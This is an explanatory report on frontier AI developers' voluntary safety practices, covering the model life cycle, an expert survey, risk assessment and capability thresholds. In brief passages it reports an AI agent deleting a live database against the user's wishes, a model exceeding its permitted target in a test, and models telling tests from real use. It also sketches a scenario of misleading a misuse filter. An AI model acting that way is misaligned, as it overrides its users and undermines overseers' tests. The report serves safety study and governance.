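# Voluntary best practices for frontier AI developers before and after release

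## Frontier developers and the life cycle of a model

Frontier AI developers, often called labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the past few years they have adopted a set of safety practices, mostly without being legally required to. These practices start before a model exists and continue for months after its release. Developers assess what harm a model could do and test it for dangerous abilities. They also widen access in stages, protect the model from theft and monitor how people use it. Another of the practices is to have an internal audit team check, on behalf of the company's board, whether the others are working.

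### What counts as a frontier model

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising a contract. "Frontier" is harder to define. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rival definitions, including one that treats the word as hype. The safety commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which on a strict reading means a handful of models at any time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a looser definition that includes any model trailing the best by no more than a year on a broad set of general tests.

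Some governments have set thresholds for training computation instead. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order used 10^26. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers now also make models more capable by letting them compute for longer during use, which a count of training operations misses. A model's capabilities also bear more directly on the harm it could cause than the amount of computation used to train it. Capability is therefore the better measure here, although it means that a model can leave the frontier without changing, because other models overtake it.

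### Who builds them

Only a few companies develop frontier models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the field in mid-November 2026, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by an independent testing firm. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked only Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, and Meta were catching up by August, when Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both as long stuck in the second tier. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

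Many of the Chinese models, and a few American ones, are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download them. They trail the leading models by some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores on a single scale on December 3, 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a Claude model reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, lagged by 177 days. Both lags are well within the one-year margin, so both models count as frontier models by that test. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and he adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

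Brundage and colleagues count a company as a frontier developer only if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. Building a product on somebody else's model is not enough. A hospital that buys a chatbot is therefore not a frontier developer, and neither is the software firm that sold it if the firm only connected an interface to a model it rents.

### Weights, safeguards, release and residual risk

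A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. For example, Amazon put Ergo's weights online on December 1, 2026, so anyone with enough computing power can now run Ergo, retrain it or try to remove its protections, and Amazon cannot recall the copies.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a locked server room or a filter that detects requests for malicious software and blocks the answers.

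Release means making a model available to anyone outside the company. A developer that gives ten outside firms access to its new model has released it, even if the public cannot use it. Access for the developer's own employees does not count, even if there are ten thousand of them. Company documents more often use "deployment", a looser term that Bengio and colleagues also apply to internal use. Amazon, for example, has promised not to deploy models above certain thresholds without safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such promises, found it unclear whether this covers Amazon's own use of a model.

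Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose a filter stops 98 of every 100 attempts to get malicious software out of a model. The residual risk depends on how likely the other two are to lead to harm, and how bad that harm would be. A safeguard can work as designed and still leave more risk than a company should accept.

### Three ways harm arises

People can misuse a model that works as its makers intended. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials, aiming to get access to accounts, sensitive information or money.

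A model's own behaviour can also cause harm that nobody intended. The World Internet Conference describes a case from July 2025 involving an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) on an online coding platform. The agent deleted the company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. Developers now test for this sort of overreach. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it has in normal service, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

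Theft of the weights is the third route. A thief gets the model without the filters and account checks on the developer's servers, and can then undo its safety training with further training. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, though intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

Distinguishing these categories matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Filtering users' requests does not stop someone who has copied the weights and runs them on a private machine, and securing a data centre does not stop an authorised agent from deleting the wrong database. Both Brundage and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues add a category for harms that build up as a whole society uses AI, such as addiction to chatbots or disruption of the labour market. These harms can occur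 without a criminal or a faulty model, and they are harder to trace to any single release.

### One model from plan to withdrawal

A hypothetical company wants to build a model called Tern. In practice, the steps in a model's life cycle overlap and developers return to earlier ones, but each step requires its own decision.

**Planning.** The company must decide whether to build Tern, how large to make it and what it should be good at. An early risk assessment and the company's safety framework inform these decisions. The framework is a published policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company says it will add safeguards or hold back. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains that risk matters this early because a model can do harm even before release if it leaks, if someone steals it or if something goes wrong while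 the company is using it.

**Training.** Tern first learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company then refines the result, largely by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. It has to decide what to leave out of the data (data filtering), perhaps laboratory methods for dangerous viruses, and what Tern should learn to refuse (refusal training). The weights also become worth stealing during training, so the company has to decide how much cybersecurity they need.

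**Testing.** Model evaluations measure how Tern tends to behave and what it can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a weapon. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack Tern to find weaknesses. The company uses the results in a pre-deployment risk assessment, where it judges whether Tern has crossed a threshold and whether the residual risk is acceptable. Test results alone do not determine whether the risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and chose to release them with additional safeguards.

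**Internal use.** The company's engineers will probably want to use Tern before any customer gets it. The company decides which staff may use it, what systems it may touch and how closely to watch it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research itself, with limited outside oversight. A risk assessment specific to internal use is meant to inform the company's decisions, backed by monitoring and limits on the model's permissions.

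In a **limited release**, the company gives a few outside organisations access to the model. It has to choose them, and decide how long to wait before widening access and what findings would make it stop. This is called staged release, and the stages can be short. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on the day it announced the model, and said that paying ChatGPT users would have it within days.

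**General release.** The company now decides whether the public will use Tern through an app, through an interface that programmers can build on, or by downloading the weights. The first two are forms of structured access, in which people use the model through a channel the developer controls, so the developer can fix a flaw for everyone at once. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

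**Updates.** A released model rarely stays the same for long. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, and the new version scored 12 points higher on one test of work at a computer's command line, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Each time the company changes Tern, it must ask whether the old risk assessment still holds. The UK government suggested that developers could carry out a new assessment after further training or when a model gains access to new tools. Monitoring after release adds evidence of how people actually use the model.

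**Withdrawal.** The company will eventually want to withdraw Tern, because something has gone wrong or a successor has made it obsolete. Plans for incident response and correction are supposed to specify in advance who can order the withdrawal, how fast engineers can carry it out and what happens to customers who depend on the model. Access can end early in a model's life. On June 16, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 as unavailable, six days after announcing its launch at the top of the firm's index. After a withdrawal, the weights stay on the developer's servers and still need guarding. If the developer has published them, it can no longer fully withdraw the model.

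Internal audit can take place at any point from planning to withdrawal, rather than as a separate step. It checks whether the people who make these decisions are following the company's stated process.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

Most of the evidence behind Tern's eight decisions would be held by one company. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on tests that nobody else saw. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private, sometimes for good reasons such as security and protecting intellectual property, though secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Some details would be dangerous to publish, since describing how a safeguard fails also shows people how to defeat it.

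Outsiders also cannot easily find out for themselves. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has multiplied by about three and a half each year since 2020, so independent researchers cannot afford to repeat the work. They may not have access to the strongest models either, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell.

Although developers know their models best, they cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they often cannot trace why it gave a particular answer. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer's private test results may mislead even the developer. Outsiders are better placed to answer some questions. A virologist, for example, may see at once how useful an answer would be to someone building a weapon, while a software engineer would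 not. Companies also want to launch quickly and win customers while they judge whether their own product is too risky to release, which Brundage and colleagues call a structural conflict of interest.

### Practices, standards, commitments and laws

Practices, technical standards, voluntary commitments and laws can all shape what a developer does at each step, and news reports often fail to distinguish them. A practice is something a company does, such as red-teaming a model before release. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out a common way of doing something, so that different companies' work is comparable. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is looser than most standards but serves much the same purpose. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required, such as Amazon's statement that above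 a threshold "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". A law, such as the EU's AI Act, binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a government can enforce it.

The same activity can move from one category to another. A company may test its models for years out of habit, then promise to do so, and a legislature may later make the testing compulsory. According to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage the risks of these models were still voluntary as of February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

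## What experts agreed that labs should do

A best practice is a way of working that informed people accept as better than the alternatives because it tends to give better results. It differs from common practice, which is what most companies do, and from a minimum standard, which is the least a company can do without being at fault. Suppose most labs test a new model for a week before release, though their customer contracts require only three days. One lab tests for a month and catches dangerous behaviour that the others miss. Three days is the minimum standard, a week is common practice, and a month is best practice, as long as the extra weeks explain the better results.

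Common practice can even fall below the legal minimum. In a well-known American case, two tugs were towing coal barges when a storm sank the last barge in each tow. According to Open Casebook's *T.J. Hooper v. Northern Barge Corp*, a radio forecast would have persuaded the captains to head for harbour, but their own radios were broken and their employer had not supplied any. Tug owners did not usually supply radios at the time, but the court still found the employer at fault. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

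### Can a best practice be rare?

It is hard to say whether internal audit is a best practice for AI labs. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, found no public sign that any leading lab had an internal audit team. That alone does not rule it out, since "best" refers to results, not popularity. But if no lab has tried internal audit, there are no results from labs to judge it by.

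Schuett and colleagues offer a simple model in which best practices emerge from companies' experiments and can then inform standards and laws. Under this model, an untried idea is only a candidate for best practice. But evidence can also come from outside AI. Internal audit has a long record in other industries, so a lab could reasonably treat it as best practice before any other lab adopted it. An idea with no record in any industry is better called a proposal. For example, one expert suggested to Schuett and colleagues that labs should be required to build groups of models with capped sizes instead of one ever larger model.

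Most AI safety practices have little track record. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, point out that AI standards are emerging unusually early, before engineers have settled on norms or had many accidents to learn from. They expect American courts to treat such standards as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of whether a company took reasonable care. In the cases they surveyed, complying with a standard almost never decided the outcome. The case for calling something a best practice therefore rests largely on expert judgement, which Schuett and colleagues set out to measure.

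### The 2023 survey

The seven researchers, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts to take part between April 26 and May 8, 2023, and 51 did. They asked about labs trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They had in mind OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and included Microsoft and Meta because those companies do similar research.

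Respondents rated 50 statements about what these labs should do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Twenty of the statements were optional, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes. The researchers drew the statements from labs' existing practices and plans, from the literature and from conversations with experts.

Every statement got a positive average rating, and the mean across all 50 was 1.39. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices had the support of 98% of respondents (50 out of 51): pre-deployment risk assessments, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits, safety restrictions on how people use a model, red-teaming, monitoring models in use, and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it. Pre-deployment risk assessment had the highest mean rating, with 47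 people strongly in favour and nobody against.

| Practice | Mean rating | Agreed | Lab staff (mean) | Others (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 98% | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 98% | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Plan for security incidents | 1.74 | 97% | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Protection against espionage | 1.63 | 97% | 1.68 | 1.62 |
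| Pausing training if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.61 | 92% | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Military-grade information security | 1.40 | 88% | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Staged deployment | 1.33 | 92% | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Internal audit | 1.29 | 86% | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Treating internal use like external release | 0.97 | 78% | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Notifying a government before deployment | 0.90 | 73% | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 0.72 | 59% | 1.22 | 0.25 |
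| Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.64 | 57% | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42% | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Staged deployment had wide support, but nearly half of those who agreed did so only "somewhat". Schuett and colleagues suspect that their statements about deployment were too general, because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. 44 of 51 people agreed with a more specific statement that labs should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

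Experts supported basic security measures more strongly than the demanding goal of eventually matching an intelligence agency's defences. Only 78% agreed that labs should comply with information security standards, but most of the rest answered "I don't know".

Few experts opposed even the practices with the least support. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, but only five of the 38 experts who rated it disagreed, while 17 were neutral or did not know. The most opposed statement was that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, and six of 37 experts disagreed with it.

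Lab staff supported pausing training, notifying governments and internal audit noticeably less than others did. All three would limit what a lab's managers can decide alone. But lab staff were much more supportive of letting rival labs' researchers examine their models, so the pattern is not consistent, and none of the differences on single statements was statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues also report that lab staff agreed more overall (a mean of 1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). That result looks doubtful, because averaging the 50 ratings in the paper's breakdown by sector gives about 1.42 for lab staff and 1.45 for academics.

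### How much of the agreement survives

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two anonymous evaluators assess the survey. Both rated it highly, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025), which discloses a minor conflict of interest in one of the evaluations. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) quotes the evaluators' criticisms.

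The sample may have favoured people who already cared about AGI safety. Nearly half of the respondents (25 of 51) worked at labs, and none reported working for a government. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind and one was at the researchers' own organisation.

The survey is limited more by its choice of invitees than by non-response. Even if all 41 non-respondents opposed pre-deployment risk assessments, the 50 supporters would still be a majority of the 92 people invited. But Schuett and colleagues concede that their list probably leaned towards experts they knew, and suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The result therefore reflects the views of AI safety and governance specialists in 2023, not those of AI researchers in general.

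The other evaluator worried about circularity, because the researchers based some statements on what labs already did and then asked lab staff whether labs should do those things. This could well have inflated support for risk assessments and red-teaming. But it cannot explain why 86% backed internal audit, 81% a board risk committee and 79% a chief risk officer, since labs did not seem to have any of these.

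The most damaging objection is that it is easy to agree in principle. One evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red-teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. The survey can't show whether they would, because its statements gave no costs or deadlines. Some statements were also hard to reject as worded, since few people would argue against "appropriate" safety restrictions or "adequate" measures against espionage. Schuett and colleagues accept that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, but they see broad support as a foundation on which others can work out the details.

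Agreement in principle may also fail to change what labs do. Participants at a workshop the researchers held during the survey suggested several reasons. A lab may give up profit for safety only if its rivals do too, cooperation between labs may raise antitrust problems, and a risk that a lab identifies and discloses could become evidence in a lawsuit against it. The gap between agreement and practice remained three years later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes many recent AI incidents as preventable with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability to get developers to adopt best practices.

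One evaluator also could not see how the results supported the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. The objection is partly right. The researchers' own search of public information suggested that labs lacked some of what respondents said they should have. This shows a gap between expert opinion and practice in 2023, but it doesn't show that closing the gap would make people safer.

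The survey is good evidence that specialists, including many inside the labs, accepted these practices in principle, but it provides little evidence about how much testing or security is enough. The ranking of the practices is somewhat informative because most of the statements were similarly abstract, but small differences in rating mean little with 51 respondents.

A better survey would help, and Reinstein called for one in August 2025, with more care over the sample and the questions. The two nearest successors don't show whether support for the 2023 list has held up, because they covered other topics. In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), all about thresholds, such as the point at which a system needs more scrutiny or a developer should pause. Participants generally agreed that neither companies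 nor governments should set thresholds alone. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged risks and the effect of mitigations in general. They expected practical measures to make AI harms less severe, but still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities above 10%.

### The UK government's nine processes

On October 27, 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published its own list, to help readers interpret the safety policies that it had asked companies to publish. It set out nine processes:

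1. **Responsible capability scaling:** the thresholds and matching safeguards of a safety framework, plus preparations to pause if the safeguards are not in place.
2. **Model evaluations and red-teaming**, including by independent evaluators.
3. **Model reporting and information sharing** with governments, other developers, independent third parties and the public.
4. **Security controls**, including for model weights.
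5. **A reporting structure for vulnerabilities**, so that outsiders who find a flaw can tell the company.
6. **Identifiers of AI-generated material**, such as watermarks.
7. **Research on the risks posed by AI**, including work with outside researchers.
8. **Preventing and monitoring misuse** of models.
9. **Data input controls and audits**, including data filtering.

Many leading companies had already committed in July 2023 to the six processes from evaluations to research. The government added the others, but did not require or recommend any particular combination. It called the document a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and warned that some items might be infeasible or undesirable.

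Both lists include risk assessment, evaluations, red-teaming, security and monitoring for misuse. This overlap adds only modest support for those practices, because both lists drew partly on what labs were already doing.

The survey included no statements about watermarks, removing dangerous material from training data or, more seriously, thresholds set in advance. Respondents agreed that a lab should pause if it detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but a lab that decides what is sufficient only after seeing the test results can always decide that its model is not dangerous enough. The UK government wanted companies to tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested lower buffer thresholds, so that a company would act before a model reached the level that worried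 it.

The government's list is vaguer about who inside a company should check all this. Its heading on capability scaling includes "robust internal accountability" and independent audits, but none of the nine headings mentions a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. Companies with very different structures could claim to meet the description, including those where the people who want to launch a model also judge whether it is safe. Staged release and background checks on key staff also lack their own headings.

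When the survey asked what was missing, respondents suggested another 50 practices. One was whistleblower protection, which appears in neither the original 50 statements nor the nine headings. Employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders that a company mostly doesn't follow a safety practice it claims to have.

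## Risk assessment before release

Pre-deployment risk assessment, the top-rated practice in the 2023 survey, is a structured judgement of what harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is and whether it is acceptable. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power were using versions of this method long before frontier AI existed.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the usual process. It begins with a decision about what the assessment will cover and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the company building the hypothetical model Tern is worried about attacks on hospitals. It would then take five steps:

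1. **Identify** how harm could happen. For example, a criminal with little technical skill might use Tern to break into a hospital's network and lock its appointment system until the hospital pays a ransom.
2. **Analyse** how likely this is and how much harm it would do.
3. **Evaluate** the result against the limit chosen at the start.
4. **Treat** the risk if it exceeds the limit, by adding safeguards, narrowing access or cancelling the release.
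5. **Reassess** the residual risk, and do so again whenever the model or the threat changes.

The word "evaluate" is confusing here because in risk management it means comparing a risk with a limit, while a model evaluation only tests the model. A company can therefore run hundreds of model evaluations without assessing a risk. If Tern breaks into seven out of ten simulated hospital networks, the result is useful evidence for the analysis, but the company can't determine from it how many criminals would try this, how many real hospitals have defences as weak as the simulated ones, or how many cancelled operations would be too many.

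### Mapping an attack

Risk analysts have dozens of techniques for working out how harm could happen, and three of them suit the hospital case.

Scenario analysis means writing out a plausible story step by step. For example, a criminal gets Tern, an AI model, to help him by claiming he has permission to test a hospital's security. Tern finds a server with a known flaw and writes code to exploit it. The criminal gets in on a Friday night, when nobody is watching, and by Monday the hospital is cancelling operations. The story shows the company where it could intervene, but covers only one route to harm.

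A fault tree covers many routes by working backwards from the harm. At each level, the analyst asks what would have to go wrong, and whether all of those things must happen or any one of them is enough:

- **The hospital loses its appointment system in an attack that relied on Tern** (both of these must happen)
  - **The criminal gets useful help from Tern** (any one is enough)
    - He tricks the misuse filter.
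    - He takes over a trusted security tester's account.
    - He runs a stolen copy of the weights.
  - **The hospital fails to stop him** (both must happen)
    - A server has a flaw that nobody has fixed.
    - Nobody notices the intrusion in time.

Analysts can then assign a probability to each failure in the fault tree. If a filter and an account check each miss 10% of criminals, and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. But if criminals can use the same false story about security testing to get past both, the figure is close to 10%. Analysts who overlook shared weaknesses like this can easily underestimate the risk by a wide margin.

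A bow-tie diagram puts the moment when things go wrong in the middle, in this case the criminal gaining control of the network. Causes are on the left, consequences are on the right, and safeguards are drawn across the paths they could interrupt. Tern's filter would be on the left, and the hospital's backups on the right. The diagram makes gaps easy to see. For example, the path that starts with stolen weights has no filter on it, and the developer controls almost nothing on the right.

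These techniques work best on a system with a known purpose and known parts, which a general-purpose model lacks. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

### A calculation with imaginary numbers

Once the company has a scenario, it can try to estimate how much harm Tern would add:

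added harm = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success × share of attempts that safeguards miss

The numbers in this example are imaginary. Criminals attempt 2,000 attacks on hospitals a year. Without Tern, 1% succeed, and with its help 4% would. Each successful attack costs $2 million, and Tern's safeguards miss 10% of attempts.

2,000 × (0.04 − 0.01) × $2 million × 0.10 = $12 million a year

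If the company has set its limit at $20 million a year, Tern passes.

Some of these inputs are easier to estimate than others. Past attacks give a rough idea of the harm per success. The company can ask novices to attack a mock network with and without Tern, and it can pay experts to try to get around the safeguards. The number of attempts is the least known, because it depends on what strangers will decide to do after the release, and no test beforehand can measure that. The verdict depends heavily on it:

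| Attempts a year | Added harm a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $3 million | Acceptable |
| 2,000 | $12 million | Acceptable |
| 3,333 | $20 million | At the limit |
| 10,000 | $60 million | Unacceptable |

If the company can't rule out 10,000 attempts, it can't honestly say that Tern passes. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the company wouldn't need to know the true number of attempts if its safeguards missed only 1% of them. The added harm would then be $6 million even with 10,000 attempts.

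The figure for safeguards is also easy to get wrong. A filter that misses 10% of requests may fail to stop far more than 10% of criminals, because they can rephrase a request and try again. If each try has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a criminal who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and the added harm in the original example rises from $12 million to $78 million.

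An average also doesn't distinguish frequent, smaller attacks from rare disasters. Losses averaging $12 million a year could mean six ordinary attacks every year or a 1% chance each year of a $1.2 billion disaster, and a society might well tolerate one but not the other. Estimates are weakest for the worst disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, because there are few past cases to learn from.

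### Capability thresholds instead of estimates

Most developers with safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead of this kind of calculation. A threshold mostly concerns one term in the formula, the gain in success rate. The company doesn't have to guess the number of attempts, but to set the threshold it still has to guess how much help, to what sort of person, is too much.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine used capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The table shows the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as of that month alongside the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026.

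| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) |
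| **Thresholds** | Four, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "High" (significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm) and "Critical" (creates a new kind of threat) | "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route |
| **Safeguards** | For weapons: misuse filters, access controls and security. For automated research: logs of all critical development work, with AI checking them | At High: safeguards before release and security during development. At Critical: safeguards during development too | Security and deployment measures for models that reach a level |
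| **Who decides** | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a cyberattack category that covers the hospital attack. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, though the company has other rules, such as its usage policy, for risks outside the framework.

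The companies also measure "help" against different starting points. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a starting point. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

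The frameworks differ in how firmly they bind the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

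### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could bring the other dangers sooner. The threshold would be reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also be reached if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. In that second case, automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

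Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a normal year. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with its earlier versions. On October 26, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it had also said that its newest model,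 Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The November 9 and November 10 statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

Companies have good reason to count their expectations in a risk assessment, because test scores reflect research that took place before the model was trained, and a company that waits for the scores will react late. However, outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

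Even people with access found it hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated from the unredacted version that it was 1.97, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Probably nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The threshold is much less specific and testable than the UK government had wanted. Anthropic had conceded in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like, and it revised the definition in April and again in July.

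Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. But Anthropic based its finding on expected progress, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies to any existing model.

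Anthropic did slow down later in the month. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also called for laws requiring risk assessments. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The reason Amodei gave for the delay was a higher standard of alignment and security, not the threshold.

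### Is capability a good stand-in for risk?

Capability tests are most informative about risk when they find that a model's capability is low. If Tern can't help anyone break into a hospital, it adds nothing to the risk of a break-in, however many criminals have access to it. This holds only if the tests brought out everything Tern can do, but a company can at least investigate that before release, unlike the intentions of criminals.

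High capability is much weaker evidence about risk. In the imaginary example, Tern's abilities stayed the same while the added harm ranged from $3 million to $60 million a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though METR thought they might have crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent if the threshold is an early warning, but crossing such a threshold does not show how dangerous a model is.

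Risk can also change when a model's capabilities do not. For example, it rises if someone steals the model's weights and falls if hospitals fix security flaws in their servers. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often leave out such outside factors, which makes it harder to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be. Thresholds also work poorly for harms that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. A mediocre model that sorts job applications could discriminate against thousands of people without coming near any threshold for weapons or cyberattacks.

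Under Google DeepMind's definition, a model reaches the first level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is closer to what matters, but it depends partly on how many people would try to cause it, so the company still has to estimate that number, which is the least known in the formula.

Companies can therefore use capability to screen for models that need a full risk assessment, but the assessment still has to consider who would use the model, what protects their targets and how well the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues point to recent proposals along these lines, which would base thresholds on detailed scenarios and numerical levels of risk.

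### Safety cases

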